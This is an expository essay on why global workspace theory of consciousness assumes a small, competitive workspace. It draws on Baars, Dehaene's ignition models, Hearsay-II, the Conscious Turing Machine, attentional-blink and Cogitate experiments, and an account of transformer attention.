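# Why global workspace theory needs limited capacity and winner-take-all access

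## What a global workspace is and what its capacity limit means

Global workspace theory is an account of how conscious and unconscious processes work together in a mind. It describes a mind as made up of many modules, which are specialised processes that each work on their own kind of input, in parallel and largely without access to one another's workings. One recognises faces, another analyses grammar, another controls the hand. The modules share a global workspace, a small store whose contents are broadcast, or sent to all the modules at once. A content is a single item in the workspace, such as a perceived object, a thought or the intermediate result of a sum. While the workspace holds a content, the person is conscious of it, in the sense of being able to report it and put it to new uses.

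Baars first set out the theory in full in *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988), and restated it in 2002 with support from early brain imaging. From 1998 onwards, Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned it into a theory about neurons. All of them describe the workspace as very small and entry to it as competitive. A shared store need not have either feature, and it is not obvious why a brain with billions of neurons should.

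### Modules, workspace and broadcast

In *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, a 2025–26 lecture course at the Collège de France, Dehaene gives the example of a driver who suddenly notices that the low-fuel light is on. The driver's visual modules may have registered the light for some time without affecting anything else. Once the driver notices it, the information becomes available to non-visual modules, so the driver can mention it to a passenger, remember a filling station near the next exit, work out whether the tank will last until home, and change lanes. In a simple car, the signal runs from a sensor in the tank to a lamp and doesn't affect the radio or the door locks. Dehaene points out that in machines built from separate programs, one program can hold information that the others don't use, and that this is typical of unconscious processing in the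 human brain.

Baars pictured the modules as an auditorium full of experts, each with a private jargon, facing problems that none of them can solve alone. Nobody can tell in advance which expert will have something to contribute, so messages go on a large blackboard at the front where everyone can read them, and each expert takes up whatever he or she understands. *Global workspace dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) makes the same point with a fire alarm, which has to reach everybody because the people needed to respond depend on where the fire is. No chairman assigns the work. Some experts may have more influence than others, but they too have to use the blackboard to reach the whole room.

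Much of what a mind does doesn't need the global workspace. A practised driver changes gear without thinking about it, and Baars argued that routine tasks like this go straight to the module, or small group of modules, already equipped to do them. The workspace is for new or ambiguous problems, where the useful knowledge might be anywhere in the system.

The neuronal version keeps this layout and maps it onto the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) describe many modular brain networks that are active in parallel. In Dehaene's current account, the workspace is a set of neurons with long-range connections, spread over the prefrontal cortex and other association areas, which the brain uses to select one relevant piece of information and make it available everywhere. The workspace's content is the pattern of activity across those neurons. Information enters the workspace by ignition, in which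 weak local activity suddenly amplifies itself into strong activity shared by many areas.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

When people call the workspace a "limited-capacity" system, they may mean any of four things:

- Small capacity: the workspace holds few separate contents at one time.
- Contested entry: candidate contents compete, so that the entry of one makes the entry of another less likely.
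- Winner-take-all: the contest is all or nothing, and even a small difference in strength ends with one candidate fully in and the rest out.
- Obligatory passage: information has to go through the workspace to get from the modules that produce it to the modules that use it.

These claims are independent of one another. A filling station with a single pump has a small capacity but no competition, because cars fill up in order of arrival and an early car delays the others without reducing their chance of getting fuel. A conference with three hundred slots and two thousand submissions has a large capacity, yet competition is fierce because every talk the organisers accept leaves less room for the rest.

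A contest need not be winner-take-all either. Under proportional representation, parties compete for a fixed number of seats, but a party with 30 per cent of the vote gets roughly 30 per cent of the seats, and a small shift in votes makes a small difference to the result. In elections to the British House of Commons, by contrast, the leading candidate in each constituency takes the seat, even if they lead by one vote. The Commons still has 650 members because each seat has its own contest. A winner-take-all rule therefore limits a store to one content only if a single contest decides the whole store.

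A stage in a process is a bottleneck only if its capacity is small and nothing can bypass it. A company may route all its mail through one server, but if the server holds millions of messages, it isn't a bottleneck. A tiny notice board in the hall isn't one either if the staff settle most of their business by telephone.

All four claims appear in Baars's book, though not with equal strength. Baars says plainly that only one message at a time can go out to the whole system. Modules "compete or cooperate" for entry, and one of the book's diagrams shows four input modules cooperating to place a single message. The winner-take-all idea is clearest in an alternative design that Baars regards as equivalent to the blackboard, in which each expert has a megaphone loud enough for the whole hall and switching on any megaphone switches off all the others. Obligatory passage is the weakest of the four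 claims, because it applies to new interactions that require many specialists, while familiar ones can bypass the workspace.

Later statements are firmer that contents compete for the workspace, but they vary more on how many it can hold at once. In a passage quoted in *Apophatic science*, Dehaene defines the conscious representation as "whichever representation, at a given time, wins the competition" for the workspace, which makes competition part of the definition. In his lectures, Dehaene says the workspace holds one mental object at a time, and a second has to wait. Baars and colleagues write that several streams of input settle into a winner-take-all equilibrium, but also that a conscious moment holds between one and four unrelated items. Reconciling these two claims requires assuming either that several contests run side by side or that the single winner is a coalition carrying several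 items.

Baars and colleagues say that a broadcast takes 100 to 200 milliseconds and that only one can occur in that time, which allows five to ten per second. A workspace with a capacity of one can therefore broadcast many items in the time it takes to read a sentence.

### The large blackboard of Hearsay-II

The term "global workspace" comes from artificial intelligence, and the program that inspired Baars, Hearsay-II, had a large shared store. Carnegie Mellon University had begun work on speech understanding in 1971–72 with an earlier system, Hearsay-I. That system had a vocabulary of under a hundred words, according to Erman and Lesser's tutorial *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*. Hearsay-I pursued one interpretation of a sentence at a time and backtracked when that interpretation failed, while Hearsay-II kept many interpretations open at once.

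It did so because speech is ambiguous at every level. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, the main account of the project, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give the example of a listener who is unsure whether one word was "till" or "tell" and whether a later one was "rings" or "brings". Those two doubts alone produce four possible phrases. To resolve such ambiguity, Hearsay-II used thirteen programs called knowledge sources, the counterpart of modules. One cut the sound signal into segments, another proposed syllables, another looked up words containing those syllables, and others strung words into phrases or rated how credible each proposal was. The programs wrote their proposals, or hypotheses, into a shared database called the blackboard rather than calling one another. Each program had a condition, such as the appearance of a new syllable, that made it a candidate to run.

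The blackboard held many hypotheses at once. The system typically put up about fifty candidate words, from a vocabulary of 1,011, at each syllable position in an utterance. Incompatible candidates for the same stretch of sound stayed on the blackboard together while evidence for and against them built up. Computing time was the scarce resource, because any new hypothesis could trigger several programs, whose output could trigger more, and running them all would have led to a combinatorial explosion. A scheduler therefore estimated how much each waiting action would help the system understand the whole sentence, and ran the one with the highest priority on each cycle.

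Judged by the four claims, Hearsay-II combines obligatory passage with a large capacity. Its programs, called knowledge sources, communicated through the blackboard, and getting a hypothesis onto it was fairly easy, although two of the programs limited how many hypotheses others created. The programs competed, winner-take-all, to act next. Hypotheses about the same piece of sound also competed, but for a place in the final interpretation rather than on the blackboard. The system interpreted 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly. A shared store can therefore be large and hold contradictory contents and still serve many specialists.

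Baars adopted the blackboard architecture of Hearsay-II but limited its capacity. In his auditorium analogy, the blackboard cannot take all the experts' messages at once because, he says, they will often contradict one another. But Hearsay-II's blackboard was full of contradictory messages, so something other than computing must have motivated the change. For Baars, it was psychology. In *On Consciousness*, a Scientific American interview, he recalls that in 1982 he combined the workspace architecture with evidence that the stream of consciousness has a limited capacity.

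### The evidence that conscious capacity is narrow

Baars's 1988 book draws on three kinds of experiment. In studies of selective attention, people who hear two dense streams of speech can follow one but are unaware of most of the other. In dual-task studies, two tasks that both need conscious effort interfere with each other, even when they seem unrelated. Baars even claims that seeing a single star on a dark night interferes with the deliberate control of a single muscle unit in the thumb. In studies of immediate memory, people can keep about seven unrelated items in mind if they rehearse them, and three or four if they do not.

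Capacity here means the number of separate items a workspace can hold at once, whatever their size. The digits 1, 0, 6 and 6 are four items for someone who sees only digits, but one item for someone who recognises the date of the Norman conquest. "Europe" or "mother" is also one item, though each is associated with a lot of knowledge. A small capacity therefore does not imply a small amount of information. The same distinction will matter for any artificial workspace whose single content is a long list of numbers.

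Baars argues that conscious capacity is limited even though a spectator in a full football stadium seems to take in thousands of details at once. The scene is highly organised, so each part helps to predict the rest, and the eyes collect it over many separate fixations. When people get only a single glance at small unrelated objects, they can accurately count no more than about four to six.

This evidence makes a strong case that something in the mind has limited capacity, but it is less clear that the evidence measures the capacity of the workspace. Baars treats short-term memory as a separate store, slightly larger than consciousness, because a person rehearsing a telephone number is not conscious of every digit all the time. Baars also accepts that some events use central capacity even though nobody reports them as conscious. The figures of seven or three to four are therefore indirect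 guides to how many contents a workspace holds.

The experiments also don't explain why the limit exists. Baars complained in 1988 that most models of the mind's architecture just assumed it, and he offered his own explanation. In 2013 Baars and colleagues wrote that the function of limited capacity still had no satisfactory explanation, and suggested that a small capacity may be a biological trade-off for global access. Theorists have given three main reasons why a small workspace with a single winner might be useful, and each raises a question that can be tested. Does a system have to admit one interpretation at a time to keep its picture of the world coherent? Does it need a single winner to settle conflicts between modules that call for incompatible actions? Does it need one shared content at each step so that all its modules work on the same problem together?

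### How a transformer works

We can also ask these questions about artificial systems that nobody designed as workspaces. The most important are today's large language models, most of which are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer language model takes in text and predicts how it continues.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in "The car is low on" is one token, the text has five positions. The model keeps a separate vector, or long list of numbers, for each position. At first this vector represents little more than the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This vector is called the position's residual stream.

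A layer has two parts. One is a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position without looking at any other. The other consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At every position *i*, a head computes a query vector *q*, which works rather like a search term. It also computes a key *k*, which works like a label that searches can match, and a value *v*, the information to pass on. To decide how much position *i* should read from an earlier position *j*, the head compares the query at *i* with the key at *j*:

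$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over position *i* and all the positions before it. A good match gives a large weight. The head then multiplies the value from each position by its weight and adds them up, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at *i*. In the example, a head working at "on" might give most of its weight to "low" and "car", bringing the information needed to continue the sentence to the last position. Since the weights add up to one, more weight for one position leaves less for the others, but the result is normally a mixture. Each layer has many heads, which work in parallel and can read from different positions.

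After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Fuel" might get 60 per cent, "gas" 20 per cent and thousands of other tokens the rest. The program that runs the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then goes through all its layers again at the new position to produce the next token.

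As the model works through a text, it stores the keys and values that its attention heads compute at every position and in every layer, so it does not have to recompute them. In the standard design, this key-value cache grows with each token. When the model moves on from "fuel", its heads can read the internal results from all five earlier positions as well as the word it has just written.

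## How competition for access ends in a single winner

A driver's fuel light may come on while a passenger is asking a question and a song is playing on the radio. If the workspace holds one content at a time, the brain has to admit one of these candidates and keep the others out. Baars's auditorium has no chairman to choose between them, so the choice has to come from how the candidates affect one another. Workspace theorists mostly describe mutual suppression, in which each candidate strengthens itself and weakens its rivals. Two computer scientists have instead proposed a tournament decided by weighted chance.

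### Two candidates that suppress each other

The smallest circuit that can pick a winner has two units, one for the fuel light and one for the passenger's question. Each unit has an activity *r*, which represents how strongly the neurons coding for that candidate are firing. It receives an input *I* from its module, excites itself with strength *w* and inhibits the other unit with strength *b*:

$$\frac{dr_1}{dt} = -r_1 + [I_1 + w r_1 - b r_2]_+ \qquad \frac{dr_2}{dt} = -r_2 + [I_2 + w r_2 - b r_1]_+$$

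The term −*r* makes a unit's activity fade when nothing drives it. The small plus sign means a negative total in the brackets counts as zero, since neurons can't fire at a negative rate. The value of *w* must stay below 1, or a unit could excite itself without limit.

Suppose the fuel light has an input of 1.0 and the question has an input of 0.9. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to the gap between them, *g* = *r*₁ − *r*₂, as long as both brackets are positive:

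$$\frac{dg}{dt} = (I_1 - I_2) - (1 - w - b)\,g$$

When *w* + *b* is below 1, the last term opposes the gap's growth more strongly as the gap widens, and the gap settles at (*I*₁ − *I*₂)/(1 − *w* − *b*). When *w* + *b* is above 1, that term changes sign, so the gap grows faster as it widens, until inhibition shuts off the weaker unit.

If *w* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, the gap settles at 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The two activities add up to 1.9/(1 − *w* + *b*), or about 1.73, so the fuel light ends near 0.96 and the question near 0.76. The circuit has doubled the difference between the candidates, but both are still active, so a workspace built this way would hold both contents at slightly different strengths.

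If *w* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 and both units start with no activity, the total in the question's brackets falls to zero after about five time units, where one time unit is the time undriven activity takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. The question's activity then dies away. The fuel light, now free of inhibition, settles at 2.0, where *r*₁ = 1.0 + 0.5*r*₁. With closer inputs of 1.00 and 0.99, the activities still settle at 2.0 and 0, but the contest takes about twelve time units.

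The winner's activity still depends on its input, so a winner with an input of 0.8 settles at 1.6 rather than 2.0. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe workspace contents similarly in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. A content is either present or absent, but its intensity can vary.

The drawback of this decisiveness is that the winner is hard to remove. Once the fuel light has settled at 2.0, it inhibits the other unit by 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, so that unit needs an input above 1.6 to become active. A question with an input of 1.5 can't activate it, even though that input is 50% stronger than the fuel light's. A siren with an input of 1.7 does activate it, reduces the fuel light's activity to zero and settles at 3.4.

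In general, a challenger needs more than *b*/(1 − *w*) times the incumbent's input, and that ratio is above 1 exactly when *w* + *b* is above 1. In this circuit, the settings that produce a single winner also favour whichever candidate arrived first, so a weak early candidate can keep out a stronger late one.

The circuit is too simple in two respects. A winner's activity never fades on its own, so the winner stays in place as long as its input lasts and no much stronger competitor appears. A candidate without competitors also faces no threshold, so an input of 0.1 produces an activity of 0.2. The neuronal version of workspace theory adds both a way for winners to fade and a threshold.

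### Ignition in simulated brains

In 2003, Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux published a simulation with more realistic neurons, which fire in separate spikes. They arranged the neurons in four areas, from A, nearest the senses, to D, the highest. As Dehaene explains in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, signals travel up the chain through one set of connections and back down through another. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) used a similar network with two competing representations in each area, and examined when activity from a stimulus spreads through the whole network.

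A stimulus first sent a brief wave of activity up the chain, which lasted about as long as the stimulus. If the stimulus was strong and long enough, the higher areas became active enough to send excitation back down, which boosted the activity that had aroused them in a self-reinforcing loop called ignition. All four areas then stayed active for 200 to 300 milliseconds, however briefly the stimulus had appeared. A stimulus too short to cause ignition produced only the first wave. When Dehaene and Changeux disabled the downward connections, ignition never happened and the response again lasted only as long as the stimulus.

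The threshold for ignition depended on a setting that represented wakefulness. At a high level of wakefulness, a 5-millisecond stimulus could cause ignition. At lower levels the network needed 15 milliseconds, and then more than 30. At the lowest levels even long, intense stimuli failed to cause ignition.

Close to the threshold, identical stimuli had very different effects. Dehaene and Changeux ran 100 trials with the same 15-millisecond stimulus and the same level of wakefulness. The first wave appeared on most trials. The second was either missing or strong, so the firing rates formed two separate clusters. Average activity was almost the same on trials with and without ignition until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, when it diverged sharply. The outcome depended on the network's background activity when the stimulus arrived. Ignition was more likely if the first signals reached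 area A while its neurons were already close to firing.

The downward loop corresponds to *w* in the two-unit circuit, and inhibition between the two groups of neurons corresponds to *b*. While one group is ignited, it suppresses the other, so a second stimulus that arrives too soon may fail to ignite. The network can also ignite without any stimulus, as when a person's mind wanders. During such an episode, a new stimulus sent a first wave up the chain but produced no ignition. A stimulus that came just before the episode would have begun ignited the network and prevented the spontaneous ignition.

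Winners in this network fade because simulated neurons that fire rapidly become harder to excite, until the loop can no longer sustain itself. When Dehaene and Changeux switched off this fatigue, an ignited state lasted more or less forever. They caution that the duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds depends on the settings they chose, and that the general result is a burst of roughly fixed length.

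In the simulations, feedback and inhibition are enough to produce sudden entry and a single winner. But the modellers built in the inhibition between the two groups of neurons, so the simulations don't show that the brain had to work this way.

### A tournament decided by weighted chance

In *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* (PNAS, 2022), Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum present the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model of a workspace in which candidates compete in a knockout tournament instead of suppressing one another. Each module submits one item, weighted by its importance. The tournament is a tree in which each node takes two items and passes one up, and an item's chance of moving up is proportional to its weight. The winner enters the workspace, and the machine broadcasts it to all the modules.

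For example, suppose four items with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 compete in two rounds. In the first round, the item with weight 5 beats the item with weight 3 with a probability of 5/8. The winner carries the pair's combined weight of 8 into the final, where it meets the winner of the other pair, which carries a weight of 2. The side with weight 8 wins the final with a probability of 8/10. The heaviest item's overall chance is therefore 5/8 × 8/10, or 50 per cent. The others have chances of 30, 10 and 10 per cent, so each item's chance equals its share of the total weight.

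Carrying the combined weight upwards makes the draw fair. If each item kept only its own weight, the heaviest would win 52 per cent of the time when it met the 3 in the first round, but 56 per cent when it met one of the 1s. With combined weights, its chance of winning doesn't depend on which item it meets first. The tournament is also quick, taking only 24 rounds for ten million modules.

Both designs admit one item at a time, but they differ in how often a weaker candidate gets in. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, the two-unit circuit always picks the first if both units start from silence, while the tournament picks it about 53 per cent of the time. In the four-item example, an item with a weight of 1 has a 10 per cent chance of winning each draw, and so a 65 per cent chance of winning at least once in ten draws. In the tournament, a low-priority warning on a dashboard would therefore reach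 the workspace eventually, whereas a strongly inhibiting circuit might keep it out for as long as the driver was busy with something else.

The tournament also gives the previous winner no advantage. An item that holds half the total weight has a one-in-eight chance of winning three draws in a row, unless its module raises the weight after winning. Thoughts are therefore easy to interrupt and harder to finish. Under mutual suppression, the current winner holds back its rivals, which makes a thought harder to interrupt. Human experiments can help to tell the two mechanisms apart by showing whether the content that gets in first keeps the next content out.

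### The attentional blink

When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, they often miss the second if it comes within a few hundred milliseconds of the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. In the 2003 simulation, it happens because the second target competes with the first and loses while the first is still ignited. According to Dehaene, this explanation predicts that the blink lasts longer when the first target is harder to process. It also predicts that people either see the second target or miss it, rather than see it faintly.

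Sergent and Dehaene tested the second prediction in *Is consciousness a gradual phenomenon?* (2004). Slides from the Collège de France (2010) describe the design. Most of the items in the stream were meaningless strings of letters. The first target was either XOOX or OXXO, and participants had to say which. The second was a number word such as CINQ, French for "five", and the delay between the two targets varied. Participants then rated the word's visibility on a 21-step scale from "not seen" to "fully seen". In a control condition, participants had no task to perform on the first target, so the researchers could separate the effect of processing it from the effect of its presence on the screen.

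The scale allowed people to report a faint or partial glimpse, but during the blink they either rated the word as highly as words outside the blink or said they hadn't seen it. A shorter delay made people more likely to miss the word, but didn't make the words they saw less clear.

Brain recordings are evidence that rounding impressions up or down doesn't fully explain why people give all-or-none ratings. In 2005, Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene recorded brain activity during the same kind of task. They concluded, as quoted in lecture slides from the Collège de France (2026), that whether people could report the word depended mostly on late waves of activity, which were present on some trials and absent on others, in the same two-peaked pattern as the ratings.

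The attentional blink fits mutual suppression better than a tournament in which every draw starts afresh, because in such a tournament the first target's win wouldn't in itself affect the second target's chances. The tournament might still explain the blink if the module handling the first target kept submitting it with a high weight. The experiment can't rule this out, but the tournament needs that extra assumption to give the first target a lasting advantage, and mutual suppression doesn't.

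### One faint sound, two kinds of response

Blink experiments use words, fast-changing pictures and a deliberate report, any of which might produce an abrupt result. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) looked for all-or-none responses in a simpler setting. Twenty people listened to continuous noise with spoken vowels hidden in it at different volumes. After each vowel, they said which one they had heard and rated how audible it was on a continuous scale. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

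The researchers focused on how much the responses varied from trial to trial, because different patterns of response can have the same average. Suppose a clear vowel produces a response of 100 and a barely audible one produces an average of 50. The brain may respond at about 50 every time, or at 100 on half the trials and 0 on the rest. The responses vary much more in the second case. If the brain switches between two states, its responses should therefore vary most when the vowel is at the threshold of hearing, and less when it is much louder or quieter. Earlier studies had mostly relied on a steep rise in the average response, which a graded process can also produce.

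For all twenty listeners, the ratings varied most near the threshold, where they fell into two clusters, one near zero and the other above 50 per cent audibility. For roughly the first 250 milliseconds after a vowel, a graded model fitted the brain recordings best. Between 250 and 700 milliseconds, a model with two distinct states fitted better, and its estimated probability was above 95 per cent for most of that period.

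The two models also predict different activity for the vowels that people missed. If the process is graded, a louder vowel should produce more activity even when the listener doesn't hear it. If it has two states, all the missed vowels should produce much the same activity as silence, whatever their volume. The recordings fitted the two-state prediction. Sergent and colleagues also predicted fairly accurately from the late activity which vowels a listener would report hearing, without training their model on anyone's reports.

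In a separate session, the same people heard the sounds while doing unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic, and didn't have to report the vowels. When asked from time to time what was on their minds, they named the sound in 19 per cent of cases, and brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after the preceding vowel predicted when they would do so. The switch between two states therefore doesn't depend on having to report. But the P300, the best-known late brain wave, did disappear in these sessions, so it seems to reflect the work of reporting rather than entry into the workspace.

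These results are good evidence of a threshold, but only one vowel appeared at a time, so the experiment couldn't show that hearing one thing prevents hearing another. A brain could have a sharp threshold for each content and still become conscious of several that crossed it together. The attentional blink is better evidence that contents exclude one another.

### The missing second ignition

The Cogitate consortium tested ignition in a different way. It brought neutral researchers together with supporters of workspace theory and of integrated information theory, a rival that identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole. Both camps helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand which results would count against their theories. In the experiment, 256 people looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds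 (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). The teams recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors around the head and, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

According to global workspace theory, ignition marks an update to the workspace's content, so the prefrontal cortex should respond briefly when a picture appears, go quiet while it stays on the screen and respond again when a blank screen replaces it. The first response did appear. It was brief however long the picture lasted, and it contained information about whether the picture was a face or an object, even when this was irrelevant to the participant's task.

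The second response was almost entirely missing. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded to the pictures, but none showed the predicted pattern of one response at the start and another at the end. A looser, exploratory search found one electrode with both responses, but they came earlier than predicted. The main analysis detected the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could find it where it existed. The consortium also found no sign in the prefrontal cortex of which particular face or object people were looking at. Signs of the direction it faced appeared only in the magnetic recordings, which may have picked up signals from elsewhere in the brain.

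Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, replies that the second ignition was "NOT a core prediction" because it depends on where people direct their attention. On this view, participants noticed each picture, turned their thoughts to something else and never registered its disappearance. The published protocol predicted an ignition at the end only if people consciously detected that the picture had gone, so this reply isn't purely an excuse after the event. The consortium answers that the switch to a blank screen clearly changed what people experienced, so the workspace should have registered it.

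The participants only had to spot certain target pictures, so we can't tell from their answers whether they noticed the others vanish. The theory's defenders can therefore explain the missing response, but this experiment can't show that their explanation is right. In a follow-up by Dehaene and members of the consortium, a picture's appearance delayed people's responses to a sound but its disappearance hardly did, which fits his explanation.

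The missing detail about faces and objects may be the more serious problem, because a workspace is supposed to broadcast the content itself. Dehaene attributes the missing detail to coarse recordings, and points to work in monkeys in which researchers could tell from groups of prefrontal neurons which of 10 to 15 pictures an animal had just seen. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for a further test in monkeys and mice.

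*GNW theoretical framework*, a reply that defends the theory, points out that the experiment used only clearly visible pictures. The experiment therefore could not compare seen with unseen stimuli, the comparison that matters most to the theory. It also did not test competition, because each picture appeared alone in the centre of the screen. The result weakens the claim that every change in experience produces an ignition in the prefrontal cortex, but it has much less bearing on whether one content keeps another out of the workspace.

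### Why the number of winners is a separate choice

Both designs can have several winners at once. Suppose four candidates form two pairs, and each candidate inhibits only the other member of its pair. With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, each pair produces a clear winner, so two contents gain access. The Blums' tournament would also admit two items if it stopped before the final. Weakening the inhibition would let rival contents remain active together, as the values of 0.96 and 0.76 in the first example show.

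A single winner therefore requires strong inhibition that reaches every candidate, including unrelated ones that don't contradict each other, such as the fuel light and the passenger's question. In the attentional blink, a pattern of Xs and Os can keep out a number word, which suggests that human brains often make unrelated contents compete. Inhibition explains how the word is kept out, but not what a brain gains by making such contents compete.

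## Keeping one coherent interpretation at a time

A brain might gain coherence by making contents compete. Baars illustrates the problem with the children's rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". Fluent speech has no physical gaps between most words, so "I scream" and "ice cream" can reach the ear as the same string of sounds. Baars imagines the listener's language modules discussing what they have heard. The module that looks up words finds both readings possible. The grammar module predicts a verb near the start of the rhyme and a noun after "for", so the modules settle on "I scream" the first time and "ice cream" the last.

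Ambiguity of this kind is very common, because a small enough piece of a sentence or a scene tends to have more than one interpretation. If the modules processed different readings of the end of the rhyme, the grammar module might start a new clause with "I" as its subject while the meaning module represented the speaker as wanting dessert, and the listener would end up with parts of two different sentences. A workspace that broadcasts one reading to all the modules would prevent this.

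### The argument from consistency

Baars makes internal consistency one of five necessary conditions for a conscious event. The case for it can be set out in five steps:

1. Many modules have to respond to the same ambiguous input.
2. Modules that rely on incompatible interpretations undo one another's work.
3. A broadcast reaches every module, so a broadcast that contained incompatible interpretations would set modules against one another.
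4. The workspace should therefore hold only contents that are compatible with one another.
5. When two interpretations are incompatible, the workspace has to admit one and keep the other out.

Baars then draws a further conclusion, that the workspace must have a small capacity and must show its contents one after another.

His own reason for the third step is that a message stays on the blackboard only if the modules that read it at least tacitly cooperate, and one that meets strong opposition soon loses its place. He suggests that the workspace may briefly broadcast an inconsistent message, but that its competing parts destroy it before other modules can adapt to it. Baars and colleagues later wrote that mutually exclusive broadcasts tend to degrade each other. This explains why a contradictory message would be short-lived, but not what a brain would lose if the message survived.

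Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, give a more practical reason. Unconscious processes weigh many interpretations and assign each a probability, but an animal has to act and can't act on all of them. In their account, the workspace receives a single sample from these interpretations, and a person can become aware of the others only through later samples.

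### Ten modules and one ambiguous sound

Suppose the evidence favours "ice cream" over "I scream" by 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose too that these odds are accurate, so that in a hundred such cases the speaker says "ice cream" about sixty times. If each module draws its own sample at those odds, any two modules will disagree almost half the time, and ten modules will hardly ever all agree:

$$P(\text{two disagree}) = 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$$

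$$P(\text{ten agree}) = 0.6^{10} + 0.4^{10} \approx 0.006$$

If the workspace draws one sample and broadcasts it, and all ten modules accept it, the modules no longer disagree. The table compares these two arrangements with a third, in which each module takes the more likely reading.

| How the ten modules choose | Two modules disagree | Any one module is right | All ten are right | All ten are wrong |
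|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each draws its own sample | 48% | 52% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| All accept one broadcast sample | 0% | 52% | 52% | 48% |
| Each takes the likelier reading | 0% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The broadcast sample makes the modules right or wrong together, though it doesn't make any single module more accurate. This is valuable when the modules have to combine their results, as in understanding a sentence. However, when the sample is wrong, no module has the right answer.

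The broadcast also has to stay the same for a while. If the workspace drew a fresh sample for each of its five to ten broadcasts per second, successive broadcasts would disagree 48 per cent of the time, and the listener would switch readings between two and five times a second. Modules still working on an earlier broadcast could be using a different reading from the rest. Dehaene and colleagues say that a decision-making system must, among other things, stick to a choice over time. Mutual inhibition would help, because it favours the content already in the workspace.

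### What happens to the losing interpretation

Ambiguous figures are the most familiar evidence that conscious contents are consistent. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two square faces can appear to be in front. As Baars points out, people see one version or the other, never a mixture in which one corner of the front face lies deeper than the rest. Something must coordinate the visual modules, because if they assigned "near" or "far" at random to each of the cube's eight corners, only 2 of the 256 possible combinations would make a proper cube.

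The same thing happens with whole scenes. In the 1950s Adelbert Ames described a trapezoidal room that looks rectangular from where the viewer stands. People walking across it appear to grow and shrink because the viewer's visual system assumes the walls have a constant height. If the viewer throws a ping-pong ball against the far wall, the room starts to look trapezoidal and the people seem to stay the same size. Viewers replace one consistent set of assumptions with another, which changes how both the room and the people look.

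Binocular rivalry lets experimenters control the conflict. When the two eyes receive slightly different views, the brain fuses them into a single scene with depth. When the views are too different to fuse, such as a face in one eye and a house in the other, people see one picture at a time and the two alternate. In a variant called flash suppression, researchers show a picture to one eye and then flash a different one to the other. The new picture replaces the old one in awareness, even though the old one is still in front of the eye. Researchers can therefore compare pictures an animal sees with pictures it doesn't, while the input to its eyes stays the same.

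In 2012, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues recorded from neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of macaques during flash suppression. Baars and colleagues, who count this study among the best evidence for the theory, report that most of the neurons became active when the monkey perceived their preferred picture. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues had earlier recorded from the visual system during rivalry. They found that about 90 per cent of cells in the areas that recognise objects followed the picture the monkey saw, compared with no more than about 20 per cent in the early visual cortex.

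The losing picture therefore remains well represented in the early visual cortex but has largely disappeared by the time signals reach the areas that recognise objects. This fits the claim that the brain broadcasts one consistent interpretation. It is weaker evidence that the workspace selects that interpretation, because the visual system may have resolved most or all of the competition before the result reached the workspace. The recordings alone don't rule out the opposite order, in which the workspace selects one picture and its feedback then suppresses activity representing the other in visual areas.

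Experiments with ambiguous words show how long two interpretations can coexist. In a typical design that Baars describes, people heard the beginning of a sentence, "They all rose", and then decided as quickly as possible whether "flower" or "stood" was an English word. "Rose" has to be a verb in that sentence, so a listener who had already used the grammar to settle its meaning should have responded faster to "stood". People showed no such advantage for the first few hundred milliseconds, and the sentence affected which meaning they chose only after that.

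Equal speed could also occur if neither meaning had become active. But Baars cites further evidence that the brain represents the conscious and unconscious meanings of an ambiguous word at the same time. Dehaene and colleagues likewise say that the brain keeps processing the unconscious alternatives in rivalry and in ambiguous words.

These results support the first step of the argument, since unconscious processing keeps incompatible readings open. They also limit the second step. Baars accepts that unconscious processors can contradict one another without trouble, and that people can hold contradictory beliefs as long as they don't notice the contradiction. Disagreement between modules causes problems only when they have to combine their results, so the argument applies only to shared tasks.

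### Agreement without a broadcast

The last row of the table shows an alternative to broadcast. If all ten modules have the same evidence and all take the likelier reading, they agree every time. When the odds are 60 to 40, they are also right more often than if they took the less likely reading 40 per cent of the time. The modules in the first row disagree because they choose at random, and a designer could remove that randomness.

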